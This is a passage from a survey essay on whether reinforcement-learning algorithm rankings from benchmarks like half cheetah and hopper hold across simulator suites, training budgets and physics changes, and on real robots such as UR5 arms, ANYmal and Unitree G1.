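The main objection to problems with known answers is that they may lack what makes running difficult, such as the abrupt change in forces when a foot touches the ground. LQR and the arm and vehicle problems have no such changes. Ouerdane and colleagues have extended the theory to problems where the best action can switch suddenly, but that is only one feature of a body hitting the ground.

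LQR is also unusually easy to search. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) showed that policy gradient methods can reach the best controller, even though the search could in principle get stuck at a worse one. There is no such guarantee for the humanoid, where random search sometimes got stuck on a poor gait. An algorithm could therefore do well on LQR and still be bad at escaping poor gaits.

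The heat problem is also smaller, requiring nine weights, while a linear policy for the current ant task needs 8 × 105 = 840. Ibrahim and colleagues can add joints and vehicles to their problems, but they acknowledge that the costs and noise must have a special mathematical form. They caution that success on these problems doesn't guarantee success when the costs or noise don't have that form.

More realistic tasks can use an approximate optimum. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated industrial processes, measures the gap between each algorithm and a strong reference controller. DDPG came within 0.008 of the reference on a chemical reactor, but the smallest gap on a crystallisation task was PPO's, at 0.211. No algorithm was best on every process. Researchers could compare half cheetah scores with the fastest known policy in the same way, but the gap would be only a lower bound on the distance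 from the optimum, and it would grow whenever someone found a faster gait.

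## Whether rankings hold on other simulated tasks

A researcher who reports a half cheetah score usually expects the winning algorithm to do well on other tasks too. Voelcker and colleagues state that, at a minimum, an algorithm that does well on a benchmark should also do well on other tasks with a similar objective. This is easiest to check on other simulated tasks.

### One hopper in three versions

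Voelcker and colleagues tested the requirement on the hopper, a one-legged body in both Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. They trained SAC and two algorithms that learn a model of the task, MBPO and ALM. MBPO uses its model to generate extra experience for SAC. ALM uses one shared objective to learn a compact description of the state, a model and a policy. The researchers ran each algorithm with 30 seeds on the standard Gym hopper, on the Gym hopper without early termination, and on the DeepMind hopper.

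On the standard Gym version, both model-based algorithms, MBPO and ALM, matched or beat SAC. On the DeepMind version, neither earned any reward, while SAC struggled but learned something. A paper that used only one of the suites could therefore have recommended either the model-based algorithms or SAC, depending on the suite.

The lack of early termination may explain part of MBPO's failure on the DeepMind hopper, but ALM's failure must have another cause. The DeepMind hopper earns nothing once it topples, but the episode continues, so much of the early experience comes from a body lying on the floor. Removing early termination from the Gym hopper hurt only one of the two model-based algorithms, MBPO. The other, ALM, scored about as well as before, and so did SAC.

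The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, tries to learn a set of distinct skills without using the task's reward. A second network predicts from the state which skill the policy is using, and the policy receives reward when the prediction is right. In the original paper, DIAYN learned a variety of moving skills on the Gym hopper. Voelcker and colleagues trained it on the DeepMind hopper and got mostly static poses, which the hopper adopted within the first 50 to 100 steps and then held. Poses are easy to tell apart, and without early termination the hopper can hold one on the floor without ending the episode. This explanation is plausible, but the hopper's body and the code also differed from the original experiment, so the lack of early termination may not be the only cause.

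The two hopper tasks differ in their bodies, observations, actions and rewards, so an algorithm might reasonably do well on only one of them. Voelcker and colleagues accept this but argue that the differences should not matter this much to a general method. They also note that TD-MPC2, another model-based algorithm, does well on the DeepMind version, so the failure doesn't extend to all algorithms that learn a model.

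Tuning is another possible cause. All four algorithms came from papers that used the Gym hopper, and each algorithm's hyperparameters stayed the same on every version. Voelcker and colleagues moderately tuned MBPO and ALM on the DeepMind version without success. A longer search might have found better settings, but a reader who sees only the Gym results would not know that one is necessary.

### Eight methods on four sets of tasks

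The ranking of methods on a single body could be due to chance. Chang and colleagues tested eight methods on five Gym tasks, 28 DeepMind tasks and two sets of HumanoidBench tasks, one with robot hands and one without. SimbaV2 and MR.Q act directly from a policy network. The others plan a few steps ahead with a learned model. They include TD-MPC2, three extensions of it (TD-M(PC)², BMPC and BOOM) and the researchers' own MRS.Q. Every method trained for a million steps with ten seeds. A Gym score of 1 matches TD3's performance, and scores on the other tasks are returns divided by 1,000. Ranks are in brackets.

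| Method | Gym | DeepMind | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRS.Q | 1.54 (1) | 0.81 (5) | 0.59 (1) | 0.58 (1) |
| MR.Q | 1.46 (2) | 0.84 (3) | 0.48 (5) | 0.31 (5) |
| SimbaV2 | 1.44 (3) | 0.84 (2) | 0.38 (8) | 0.18 (8) |
| MR.Q with planning | 0.67 (4) | 0.65 (8) | 0.46 (6) | 0.38 (3) |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 (5) | 0.76 (7) | 0.51 (4) | 0.44 (2) |
| BOOM | 0.61 (6) | 0.83 (4) | 0.55 (3) | 0.23 (6) |
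| BMPC | 0.54 (7) | 0.86 (1) | 0.40 (7) | 0.38 (4) |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 (8) | 0.78 (6) | 0.58 (2) | 0.22 (7) |

Eight methods form 28 pairs. The method that did better on Gym also did better on the DeepMind suite in 13 pairs, on HumanoidBench without hands in 13, and on HumanoidBench with hands in 18. Random guessing would get 14 pairs right on average, so the Gym ranking was almost no help in predicting the order on the DeepMind suite or on HumanoidBench without hands.

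Some of these reversals mean little, because MR.Q, SimbaV2 and BOOM are almost tied on the DeepMind suite. But the reversal between TD-MPC2 and SimbaV2 is too large to be chance. TD-MPC2 is last on Gym and second on HumanoidBench without hands, while SimbaV2 is close to the top on Gym and last on both HumanoidBench sets. Their 95% intervals are far apart on Gym and on HumanoidBench without hands.

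Chang and colleagues used each developer's default settings, which differed. On HumanoidBench, SimbaV2 and both versions of MR.Q held each action for two steps, while MRS.Q, TD-MPC2, BMPC and BOOM chose a new action at every step. The difference may have affected SimbaV2's rank, although MR.Q did slightly better with two steps than with one.

The table also shows some stability in the rankings. MRS.Q leads on three of the four sets with one set of hyperparameters, and Lyu and colleagues report that DR.Q, also with fixed hyperparameters, generally matches or beats strong rivals on the same three suites. Both results come from the developers of the winning method. Omi and colleagues found subsets of tasks that put different algorithms first, so the choice of tasks can change which method leads.

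### Which differences reverse the order

Four bodies appear in both Gym and the DeepMind suite, which narrows the possible causes. The table shows the average returns that Chang and colleagues report for three of the methods.

| Task | SimbaV2 | TD-MPC2 | BMPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym half cheetah | 13,168 | 11,188 | 14,319 |
| DeepMind cheetah, running | 919 | 915 | 888 |
| Gym hopper | 3,483 | 267 | 32 |
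| DeepMind hopper, hopping | 287 | 455 | 451 |
| Gym walker | 5,214 | 1,537 | 145 |
| DeepMind walker, running | 820 | 809 | 858 |
| Gym humanoid | 9,326 | 297 | 220 |
| DeepMind humanoid, running | 182 | 197 | 396 |

SimbaV2 scores many times as much as BMPC on the Gym hopper, walker and humanoid. BMPC's hopper return is 32, barely above the 19 of a random policy. On the DeepMind versions of the same bodies, BMPC is ahead. The ranking is reversed for the half cheetah, where BMPC leads on the Gym version and is only slightly behind on the DeepMind one. The half cheetah is the only one of these Gym tasks that never ends early. A researcher who tested BMPC only on the half cheetah would miss its failure on the other three bodies.

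Chang and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 with and without planning, and their results support the link to early termination. Planning raised the half cheetah return by about 6,500 but lowered the return on all four Gym tasks that can end early. On the DeepMind tasks, which don't end when the body falls, planning helped on 11 of the 12 they list.

They trace the harm to overestimation. The planner chooses the actions during training, but the network that estimates future reward is trained as if the policy network will choose them. The planner therefore tries actions that the estimates don't cover well, and it favours those whose value is overestimated. MRS.Q counters this by training ten such networks and using the lowest estimate. Cutting the ten to two lowered the Gym score by 0.63 but the DeepMind score by only 0.04, so an ablation on the DeepMind suite alone would have suggested that the extra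 networks made almost no difference.

Early termination can't be the whole explanation. When Chang and colleagues added planning to MR.Q, its half cheetah return fell from 12,939 to 4,544, although no episode of that task ends early. The Gym and DeepMind versions also differ in their rewards. TD-M(PC)², BMPC and BOOM did not originally support tasks that end early, so Chang and colleagues had to add a prediction of when an episode would end. Some of the low Gym scores may reflect that addition.

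In the hopper experiment, by contrast, MBPO did worse when early termination was removed. MBPO's developers had used Gym, where a fall ends the episode, while TD-MPC2's original code was for tasks without such endings. Perhaps algorithms do best under the rules their developers used. SimbaV2 is an exception, since its developers had used HumanoidBench without hands and it still came last there.

The number of joints also seems to matter. The two HumanoidBench sets use the same robot and mostly the same tasks, but in one set the robot has hands with many extra joints. TD-MPC2 drops from second without hands to seventh with them, and its score falls from 0.58 to 0.22, while MRS.Q's score hardly changes. Adding planning to MR.Q slightly lowered its score without hands but raised it from 0.31 to 0.38 with them. Extra joints can therefore change whether planning helps, even when the robot's goal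 stays the same.

### Counting steps or counting hours

A ranking can also reverse on a single task when researchers compare algorithms at equal training time instead of equal numbers of simulated steps. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 DeepMind tasks with six seeds each. They plotted the same runs against both simulated steps and training time. SAC and TD-MPC2 ran one simulator at a time, as they do by default, while PPO collected experience from 2,048 simulators at once on a graphics processor.

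SAC and TD-MPC2 generally learned in fewer steps than PPO, but PPO often reached high returns in fewer hours. Both results were clear on a task in which a robot finger has to keep an object spinning. With 2,048 parallel simulators, a million steps take less than half an episode in each one, so PPO can use many more steps without taking much longer. A half cheetah curve plotted against simulated steps therefore doesn't show PPO's time advantage, which is the one that matters most to someone with a fast simulator and limited time.

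The plots against steps show the mean of the six runs. The plots against time show all six runs but highlight the best, which suits someone who needs only one good policy. A reader who compares PPO's mean curve with its highlighted curve is therefore comparing the average of its runs with the best one, as well as steps with hours.

The larger limit is that only PPO had parallel simulators. Parallel PPO often takes less time than ordinary SAC, but this doesn't show that PPO learns faster on equal terms. Hamed and colleagues leave parallel versions of the other algorithms to future work, though parallel versions of SAC already exist. Wu and colleagues started from one of them, FlashSAC, and tested which of its parts still help when experience is plentiful.

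One of these parts rescales the network's weights after every update. It helped when experience came from a few simulators, because it kept the value estimates stable in situations that the stored experience barely covered. With many simulators, the experience was varied enough not to need this, and the rescaling mainly stopped the network from fitting it well. Training two value networks and using the lower estimate, as SAC does, also became unnecessary on some robot tasks. Wu and colleagues therefore built two versions of their algorithm, WarpSAC. These beat FlashSAC by 4.5% on nine tasks with scarce experience and by 23.1% on fourteen with plentiful experience, measured by the area under the learning curve.

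Even if an ablation on the half cheetah correctly shows that a component helps when experience is scarce, that component may not help when training uses thousands of simulators.

Planning also lengthens training. On Gym, MRS.Q scored about 5% more than MR.Q, but its half cheetah training took about five times as long. Most of the extra time goes into planning, since giving MR.Q ten value networks without planning lengthened its training only from 10 hours to 16.

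### Changing the physics

Hamed and colleagues used the same three algorithms to test *domain randomization*, which means varying masses, friction and other physical values during training so that the policy tolerates differences in them. Engineers often combine it with PPO, possibly because SAC and TD-MPC2 cope badly with such variation. To test this, they trained each algorithm with no variation and at four increasing levels of it. They also varied joint damping and motor strength. The numbers in the table are multiples of the normal values.

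| Setting | Mass | Friction | Limb length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | 0.85–1.15 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate training | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Broad training | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive training | 0.5–1.8 | 0.3–2.0 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Mild test | 0.85–1.15 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Shifted test | 0.7–0.85 or 1.15–1.3 | 0.5–0.7 or 1.3–1.5 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

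Each test used 15 fixed bodies drawn from its ranges, with ten episodes per body and no further training. Domain randomization did not consistently favour any of the three algorithms. For example, it greatly improved SAC on two walker tasks, and all three algorithms did well on the finger task after narrow training.

Training with more variation did not always help, either. Broad and extensive training covered all the values in the shifted test, but the policies it produced often did no better on that test than policies from narrow or moderate training. With a wider range, a policy has to learn to control more kinds of body and gets less practice with each.

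Modest changes to the physics therefore look less likely to reorder these algorithms than a change of suite. The evidence is limited, though, because Hamed and colleagues used only the best of the training runs for each test, so an algorithm that often failed under randomization could still look good. All the tests also ran in the same simulator with different parameter values. They did not change how the simulator computes contacts or add sensor noise or delay.

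### An update rule found on the ant

The strictest test of whether a result carries over is to design an algorithm on one body and then try it on others. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) did this with a computer search for a better version of PPO's update rule. The experiments used Brax, a simulator that runs thousands of bodies at once and has its own ant, half cheetah and humanoid.

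Let r be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and let A be the action's advantage. PPO's rule amounts to maximising rA minus a penalty, which cancels any gain from moving r beyond the clipping limit. Lu and colleagues replaced the penalty with a small neural network that takes only r and A as inputs, and started it close to PPO's penalty. They then changed the network's weights at random, trained an ant from scratch with each variant, and moved the weights towards the variants whose ants scored best. This resembles the random search that Mania and colleagues applied to policies, except that each trial is a complete training run. With 32 variants in each of 672 rounds, the search trained about 21,500 ants for 30 million steps each.

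The resulting rule, LPO, beat PPO on most of the Brax tasks over ten seeds, although the search had used only the ant. Lu and colleagues then studied the network and wrote a short formula with the same main features, which they called DPO:

- if A ≥ 0: penalty = max(0, (r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A/2))
- if A < 0: penalty = max(0, A log r − 0.6 tanh(A log r/0.6))

Suppose PPO's clipping limit is 20% and an action with an advantage of 1 has become 50% more likely. PPO then gives no incentive to raise its probability further. DPO keeps about 94% of the original incentive, and this share shrinks as the probability or the advantage grows. For an action with an advantage of −1, PPO stops lowering the probability once it has fallen by 20%. DPO keeps lowering it until it has fallen by about 44%, and raises it again if it falls further. The policy therefore keeps trying actions that currently look bad.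 DPO performed about as well as LPO on the Brax tasks.

The narrow inputs probably help explain why the rule worked on other bodies. The network doesn't receive the number of legs, the size of the reward or anything else specific to the ant, so it has little opportunity to specialise. Searches on other single bodies produced rules with similar features. A search on a mixture of tasks, started from scratch instead of from PPO's penalty, did much worse. Because the starting point changed along with the tasks, that result doesn't show that searching on one task is better than searching on several.

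All the running tasks used the same simulator and the same PPO program. Lu and colleagues warn that the rule may have adapted to details of that program, which was designed to reduce the hours of training rather than the number of steps. They also tried the rules on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with settings they had tuned for PPO. The Brax results are good evidence that an improvement found on one running body can help on others under the same conditions, but weaker evidence that it can help with other code or other kinds of task. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares several ways of searching for such rules, notes that learned algorithms often transfer poorly.

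Newer searches change more of the algorithm, which gives them more ways to specialise. In *RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote the code of SAC, PPO and DQN. For each task, the researchers screened the candidate programs with short training runs, then chose among the best five using full runs of a million steps. They then tried four of the programs on other running and walking tasks from Gym and the DeepMind suite. Three each improved the score on six or seven of the eight tasks they had not been selected on, but the fourth, selected on the Gym walker, improved it on only two. Li and colleagues attribute this to its code changing settings at fixed step counts that did not suit the other tasks.

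The search also changed which algorithm scored higher on the Gym hopper. SAC led PPO by 2,475 to 1,920 before the search, and PPO led by 3,526 to 2,781 after it. Each score comes from three seeds, and the same three runs were used both to select a program and to score it, which tends to inflate the selected program's score.

The starting code mattered even more on the half cheetah. The search raised the return from 5,094 to 9,054 when it started with the team's own SAC, but only from 11,002 to 11,065 when it started with a stronger public version. Most of the apparent discovery on this task could therefore be a repair of weak code, which would not help someone who already had a good implementation.

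## Whether gains carry over to real robots

All the rankings so far come from simulators, where a fall does no damage and simulated time stops while the policy computes its next action. Anyone who wants to use these algorithms on a robot needs to know whether a policy trained in simulation will still work on the machine and, separately, whether the algorithm with the highest score on the half cheetah or the ant will also be the best one for the robot. If a robot walks with a policy trained in simulation, that shows only that the policy works on the machine, because an algorithm with a lower score might have trained a better walker.

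The best algorithm also depends on where the learning happens. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) point out in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy* that an agent learning in the real world has a single body and can't restart from a state of its choice. The reward it earns while learning also matters. Someone who only wants a good policy from a simulator can run a thousand copies at once and keep the best policy. The usual half cheetah protocol, with one simulator and a million steps, resembles learning on a real robot more than the way engineers now train most walking robots, in many simulations at once.

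### Four algorithms on three commercial robots

*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots* (Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues, 2018) was the first extensive comparison of several learning algorithms on several physical robots. All the learning took place on the hardware. The study tested TRPO, PPO, DDPG and Soft Q-learning, a forerunner of SAC that also rewards varied actions.

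| Robot | Task | Steps per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR5 industrial arm | Reach a random target with two joints | 150,000 | 3 hours |
| UR5 industrial arm | Reach a random target with six joints | 200,000 | 4 hours |
| Dynamixel motor | Turn to a target angle | 50,000 | 45 minutes |
| Dynamixel motor | Follow a moving target | 150,000 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Create 2, a hobbyist version of the Roomba vacuum cleaner | Drive forward fast in a small walled arena | 40,000 | 2 hours |
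| Create 2 | Dock with a charging station | 300,000 | Varied |

For each algorithm, they drew 30 random combinations of seven hyperparameters and ran each combination once on the two-joint arm task and once on the motor's target-angle task. They then ran each algorithm on the four remaining tasks with its best combination from the arm task. The study took more than 450 runs and 950 hours of robot time.

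DDPG did poorly on all the arm and motor tasks, and the researchers did not try it on the Create 2. Soft Q-learning learned fastest on the arm and the motor. TRPO was the least sensitive to its hyperparameters, and its final performance was never far below the best. PPO learned on every task it was tested on. The researchers tested only TRPO on docking, in two runs, so the algorithms cannot be compared on that task.

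Half cheetah scores would have been a poor guide to this order. Mahmood and colleagues took TRPO and PPO from OpenAI Baselines and DDPG from rllab, and Henderson and colleagues had tested code from the same collections in simulation. On the half cheetah, PPO scored highest and TRPO came a distant last, so a researcher who had looked only at that task would have discarded TRPO, the most dependable algorithm on the robots. On the hopper, TRPO and PPO were almost tied and DDPG was far behind, which is much closer to the robot results. The comparison is rough, since the settings differed and reaching for a target has little in common with hopping.

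Hyperparameters mattered at least as much as they do in simulation. Each algorithm learned effective behaviour with some of its 30 hyperparameter combinations and failed to learn with others, and Mahmood and colleagues concluded that the choice of hyperparameters may matter much more than the choice of algorithm. Combinations that worked on the arm tended to work on the motor too, although their ranking changed.

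Two other findings would never appear in a table of simulated returns. With many of its settings, soft Q-learning explored so aggressively that it overheated the motors and ended overnight experiments. Simple hand-written controllers also outperformed the learned policies overall, by a large margin on some tasks, so ranking the four algorithms against each other does not establish that any of them is worth using. The learned policies were more competitive at docking, where it is hard to write a good controller by hand.

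### What the wiring changes

The same group had already studied why the arm task is hard on a real robot even though TRPO can solve a similar Gym task in a few thousand steps. In *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018), Mahmood, Korenkevych, Komer and Bergstra kept TRPO and its hyperparameters fixed and varied the connection between the computer and the arm.

In one experiment, TRPO learned effectively on a physical robot arm using the settings that had worked best overall on five Gym tasks. The arm had a wired connection and received a new action every 40 milliseconds. Repeated runs gave similar learning curves.

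Small changes to the set-up then made learning worse. Sensor readings arrived about every 8 milliseconds over the cable, but switching to Wi-Fi made the gaps vary from 0.2 to 127 milliseconds, which impaired learning. So did adding delays, or choosing actions much more or less often than every 40 milliseconds. When the interval between actions is too short, successive observations differ too little to show what the last action did, and when it is too long, control becomes coarse and data arrive slowly. Commanding joint speeds also worked much better than commanding smoothed joint positions.

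In the half cheetah task, the simulator fixes these choices for everyone. On hardware, two laboratories could rank the same algorithms differently because only one of them used Wi-Fi.

### Repeating the arm experiment

Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on another UR5 arm in *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019). They ran the five best of the 30 settings for TRPO and the five best for PPO ten times each, with different seeds, which took 300 hours. The original scores came from one run per setting.

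| Setting | TRPO, original | TRPO, repeated | PPO, original | PPO, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 136 | 177 | 137 |
| 2 | 139 | 140 | 150 | 87 |
| 3 | 131 | 112 | 138 | 90 |
| 4 | 123 | 98 | 137 | 119 |
| 5 | 123 | 107 | 136 | 82 |
| Average | 135 | 118 | 148 | 103 |

PPO led TRPO in every row of the original scores. In the repetition, TRPO was ahead on average, and the best settings of the two algorithms were practically tied. The order of the settings also changed. Lynnerup and colleagues excluded one failed PPO run of the fourth setting as an outlier, which slightly favours PPO in the comparison.

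Selection probably accounts for much of the drop, since the five highest of 30 single runs are likely to include some that were lucky. Luck raises the top scores more when an algorithm's scores vary more. PPO's repeated scores had wider confidence intervals than TRPO's for most settings, and its average fell by 45 points, compared with 16 for TRPO.

Lynnerup and colleagues also tested whether their results were compatible with the original scores. They ran six tests for each of the ten settings and reported that 55 of the 60 rejected the original score as too high. This count overstates the evidence against the original scores, because the six tests for a setting all use the same ten runs. The tests also compare a single original run with a distribution of ten-run averages, which vary less than single runs do. The researchers concluded that one run is not a representative sample, and did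 not dismiss the original study as irreproducible.

The hardware itself added variation. When the researchers ran TRPO ten times on the arm with the same seed, the first seven learning curves stayed close together and the last three diverged, for reasons they never found. The curves from ten runs in the manufacturer's simulator all stayed close together.

### A simulated gait that failed on the machine

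Mahmood's and Lynnerup's teams trained directly on real robots. Raffin's team, which had compared sine-wave oscillators with learning algorithms on the Gym tasks, trained policies in simulation and then copied them to a real robot. The robot was the size of a cat and, like the ant, had four legs and eight joints. It also had a spring between each motor and the part it moved. The reward was the distance covered in five seconds. Raffin's team gave SAC and the oscillators a million simulated steps each.

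| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 5% |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 65% |

SAC outperformed the oscillators by almost 50% in simulation, but the real robot barely moved under SAC's control. The oscillators produced the robot's fastest recorded walking gait.

The cause was how abruptly the commands changed. A policy such as SAC's sets a new target angle for every joint 60 times per second, and this reward did not discourage large changes from one step to the next. Suppose the policy switches a joint's target between −0.5 and 0.5 radians at every step. The joint would have to turn at 60 radians per second, or almost ten revolutions per second, to keep up. A sine wave of the same size that repeats twice per second requires at most about 6 radians per second. The simulator included the springs but not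 the dynamics of the motors, so it left out the limits on how quickly a real motor can respond. On the robot, SAC's rapid switching produced jerky movements that hardly carried the body forward and could damage the motors.

This is a clear but narrow case of a simulated ranking reversing on hardware. The test used one robot, and the ten test episodes per method measured how consistently a trained policy walked, not how often training would produce a good one. Raffin and colleagues also deliberately left out domain randomization and any penalty for abrupt commands, to see how each method does without such help. The oscillators' equation makes their commands smooth without a penalty, but an engineer using SAC on a robot would normally add one. The experiment does not show which method would do better in that case.

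### PPO and SAC on walking robots

Researchers developed PPO and SAC largely on Gym tasks and video games, and engineers have since used both to train real robots to walk. This is the best argument that benchmark progress has helped robotics, but in each case the engineers added a good deal to the algorithm.

| | Minitaur, 2018 | ANYmal C, 2021 | Unitree G1 and Booster T1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
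| Body | Small, four legs | Large, four legs | Humanoids |
| Algorithm | SAC with a self-adjusting bonus | PPO | FastSAC and FastTD3 |
| Training | About 2 hours on the robot | Under 20 minutes in simulation | 15 minutes in simulation |
| Parallel simulation | None | 4,096 robots | Thousands of robots |
| Randomization | None | Ground friction, sensor noise, pushes | Mass, friction, motor gains, delays, pushes |
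| Reward | Distance, minus penalties for rolling over, folded front legs and jerky motion | Nine terms | Fewer than ten terms |
| Smoothing | Penalty on acceleration, and smoothed actions for the first 50 episodes | Penalties on acceleration and on changes in the target angles | Penalty on changes in the action |

#### SAC on the Minitaur

*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) trained a Minitaur robot from scratch without any simulated experience. After about 400 attempts and 160,000 steps, it walked at 0.32 metres per second. It practised only on flat ground but also managed a slope, a pile of wooden blocks and a set of steps in all ten repetitions of the tests.

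Training the robot required measures that the ant task does not. The robot's sensors gave only the joint angles, the body's tilt and how fast the tilt was changing, and its commands took effect late. Because the current observation was not enough to predict what would happen next, Haarnoja and colleagues added the last five observations and actions to the policy's input. A motion-capture system measured the distance used in the reward, and people put the robot back on its feet between attempts.

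SAC maximises the reward plus α times a measure of how varied the actions are. If α is too large, the bonus for variety outweighs the reward for walking. The right α depends on the size of the rewards, which differs greatly between tasks. A half cheetah running at 5 metres per second receives a reward of about 5 per step. The Minitaur's reward per step was the distance it covered in a fiftieth of a second, which is about 0.006 at its final speed. Haarnoja and colleagues' main change to SAC was therefore to have the algorithm adjust α during training to keep the variety near a fixed target.

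Their tests show how a set of benchmarks can hide a weakness. With a fixed α, SAC worked well on the half cheetah, walker and ant when the researchers multiplied the rewards by a number between 1 and 10. A simulated Minitaur needed a multiplier about 100 times larger. They warned that the standard tasks are alike in ways that are easy to overlook, so results from those tasks alone might not generalise even to tasks that look similar. The version that adjusts α itself did about as well as carefully tuned SAC on the Gym tasks, so the returns alone gave little reason to prefer it. Its advantage became clear on a new body, where it worked with the same hyperparameters.

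#### PPO on ANYmal

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained PPO on 4,096 simulated copies of ANYmal at once. The run used about 147 million steps, equal to 34 days of walking for one robot, and finished in under 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

The researchers kept PPO's 20% clipping limit and a discount factor of 0.99, but changed how they collected data. Each robot took only 24 steps between updates, and each update used almost 100,000 steps across all the robots. Handling time limits correctly, which the original Gym interface made difficult, raised the reward by roughly 10% to 20%.

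Most of the other additions were outside the algorithm. The robots began on easy ground and moved to steeper slopes and higher stairs as they improved. A separate neural network imitated the real motors, whose springs are hard to simulate. The researchers based the sensor noise on measurements from the real robot and pushed each simulated robot every 10 seconds of simulated time. Some early policies dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low, so the researchers adjusted the reward weights until the gait suited the machine.

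The real ANYmal then climbed up and down stairs without further training. Rudin and colleagues had to cap its speed at 0.6 metres per second because its map of the ground was less accurate than the simulated one. The actuator model and the penalties on abrupt commands address the same problems that stopped SAC on Raffin's elastic quadruped. This suggests that much of that failure may be due to the lack of these additions rather than to SAC itself.

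#### Humanoids in 15 minutes

SAC and TD3 were slower to benefit from parallel simulation. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) adapted both to train on thousands of simulated humanoids using a single graphics processor. The policies learned to follow speed commands on rough ground despite pushes, delayed actions and randomized bodies. In simulation, both algorithms reached good performance in far less time than PPO, which struggled when pushes came every one to three seconds.

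A straightforward version of FastSAC had been unstable, so Seo and colleagues normalised the signals inside the networks, limited how much the actions could vary, and set each action's range from the joint's limits. They also averaged the two value networks' estimates, because using the lower one, as SAC and TD3 normally do, worked less well here. Using the lower estimate had helped TD3 on the Gym tasks, but this benefit did not carry over to the humanoids.

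Like the Gym humanoid's reward, this one includes a survival bonus, and an episode ends if anything but the feet touches the ground. But the reward also depends on how well the robot follows changing commands, and it penalises leaning, crossed feet and abrupt actions. The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up, so they don't discourage its first attempts to move.

FastSAC policies controlled a real Unitree G1 through a dance of more than two minutes. *FastDSAC* (2026) also ran a later descendant of SAC on a G1, keeping the core hyperparameters used in simulation but adjusting the discount factor and a few other settings.

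#### How much credit the benchmarks deserve

These robots are good evidence that algorithms from simple benchmarks can be useful elsewhere, because the same basic update rules worked on bodies that the algorithms' designers had never tried. It is harder to tell whether an algorithm that scores higher on a benchmark will also work better on a robot, and the results so far are less encouraging.

PPO is the clearest example of an algorithm that scores poorly on half cheetah but is widely used to train robots. In the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, its half cheetah score was only about a sixth of TD3's. Yet Hamed and colleagues describe PPO as the predominant algorithm for training robots and find few examples of SAC or TD-MPC2 in sim-to-real work. They attribute PPO's popularity to how well it uses parallel simulators, which the half cheetah protocol does not measure.

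PPO's popularity does not prove its quality either. According to Seo and colleagues, widely used robot-training software often supports only PPO, so many engineers may never have compared it with anything else. Seo's results suggest that adapted versions of SAC and TD3 train faster than PPO, but that comparison took place in simulation. The demonstrations on the G1 show that FastSAC works on hardware, but not that it works better than PPO there.

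### When the robot does the learning

Sample efficiency matters far more on a physical robot than in simulation, because every step takes real time and wears out the motors. It has improved on robots as well as on the benchmarks. Four years after the Minitaur took two hours to learn to walk, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a four-legged robot to walk outdoors in 20 minutes, on surfaces including grass and soft mulch. They credit recent progress in algorithms and a carefully tuned low-level controller. Since the robot and the controller also changed, the sixfold saving does not measure the improvement in the algorithms alone.

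In a cheaper experiment, *BricksRL* (2024) compared algorithms on one of its LEGO robots, a small walker that trained for 75 episodes in about 70 minutes. DroQ, a variant of SAC that makes more updates per step, learned to walk in 5 to 10 episodes, or about 15 minutes. The extra updates saved time on the robot but made DroQ slower in simulation, where it needed about 20 minutes to finish 75 episodes, compared with one to three minutes for TD3 and SAC.

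### Realistic bodies

Algorithm rankings may not transfer to real robots, partly because the Gym bodies, which date from around 2012, do not resemble real machines. The 75 cm ant, for example, weighs less than a kilogram. According to the Farama Foundation, every release after version 1 improved the surrounding software but kept the same bodies.

Copying a policy to a real robot is pointless if it was trained on an unrealistic body. An unrealistic body matters less when comparing algorithms, which could in principle rank in the same order in simulation and on a real robot. Users can check whether a more realistic body changes the ranking by loading a real robot's model into version 5 of the tasks, but the simulated robot still runs in one fixed direction with perfect sensors and no delay.

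*MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) changed the tasks as well as the bodies. The library runs many copies of MuJoCo on a graphics processor and includes models of more than a dozen commercial and research robots. In its main walking task, the policy must follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning, as if from a joystick. Other tasks ask a four-legged Unitree Go1 to stand on its front legs or get up after a fall. Training adds sensor noise and varies the physics. The library also contains most of the DeepMind Control Suite, which its developers describe as entry-level tasks for getting to know the software.

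The team transferred policies to six robots in under eight weeks. A Go1 walked on grass and concrete, and three humanoids followed commands indoors. Training on two GPUs took under 15 minutes for the smallest humanoid and under 30 for the other two.

The results with arms and hands include scores from the hardware. An arm turned a block to the right position and angle in about 86% of 35 trials, and another policy picked up a small cube in all 12 trials. A robot hand that had to keep turning a cube managed a median of 3.5 turns before it failed, with a range of 1 to 27. These tests show that policies trained in simulation often work on real robots. The library is better suited to comparing algorithms this way, but Zakka and colleagues did not run competing algorithms on the robots.

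### Direct tests of whether rankings transfer

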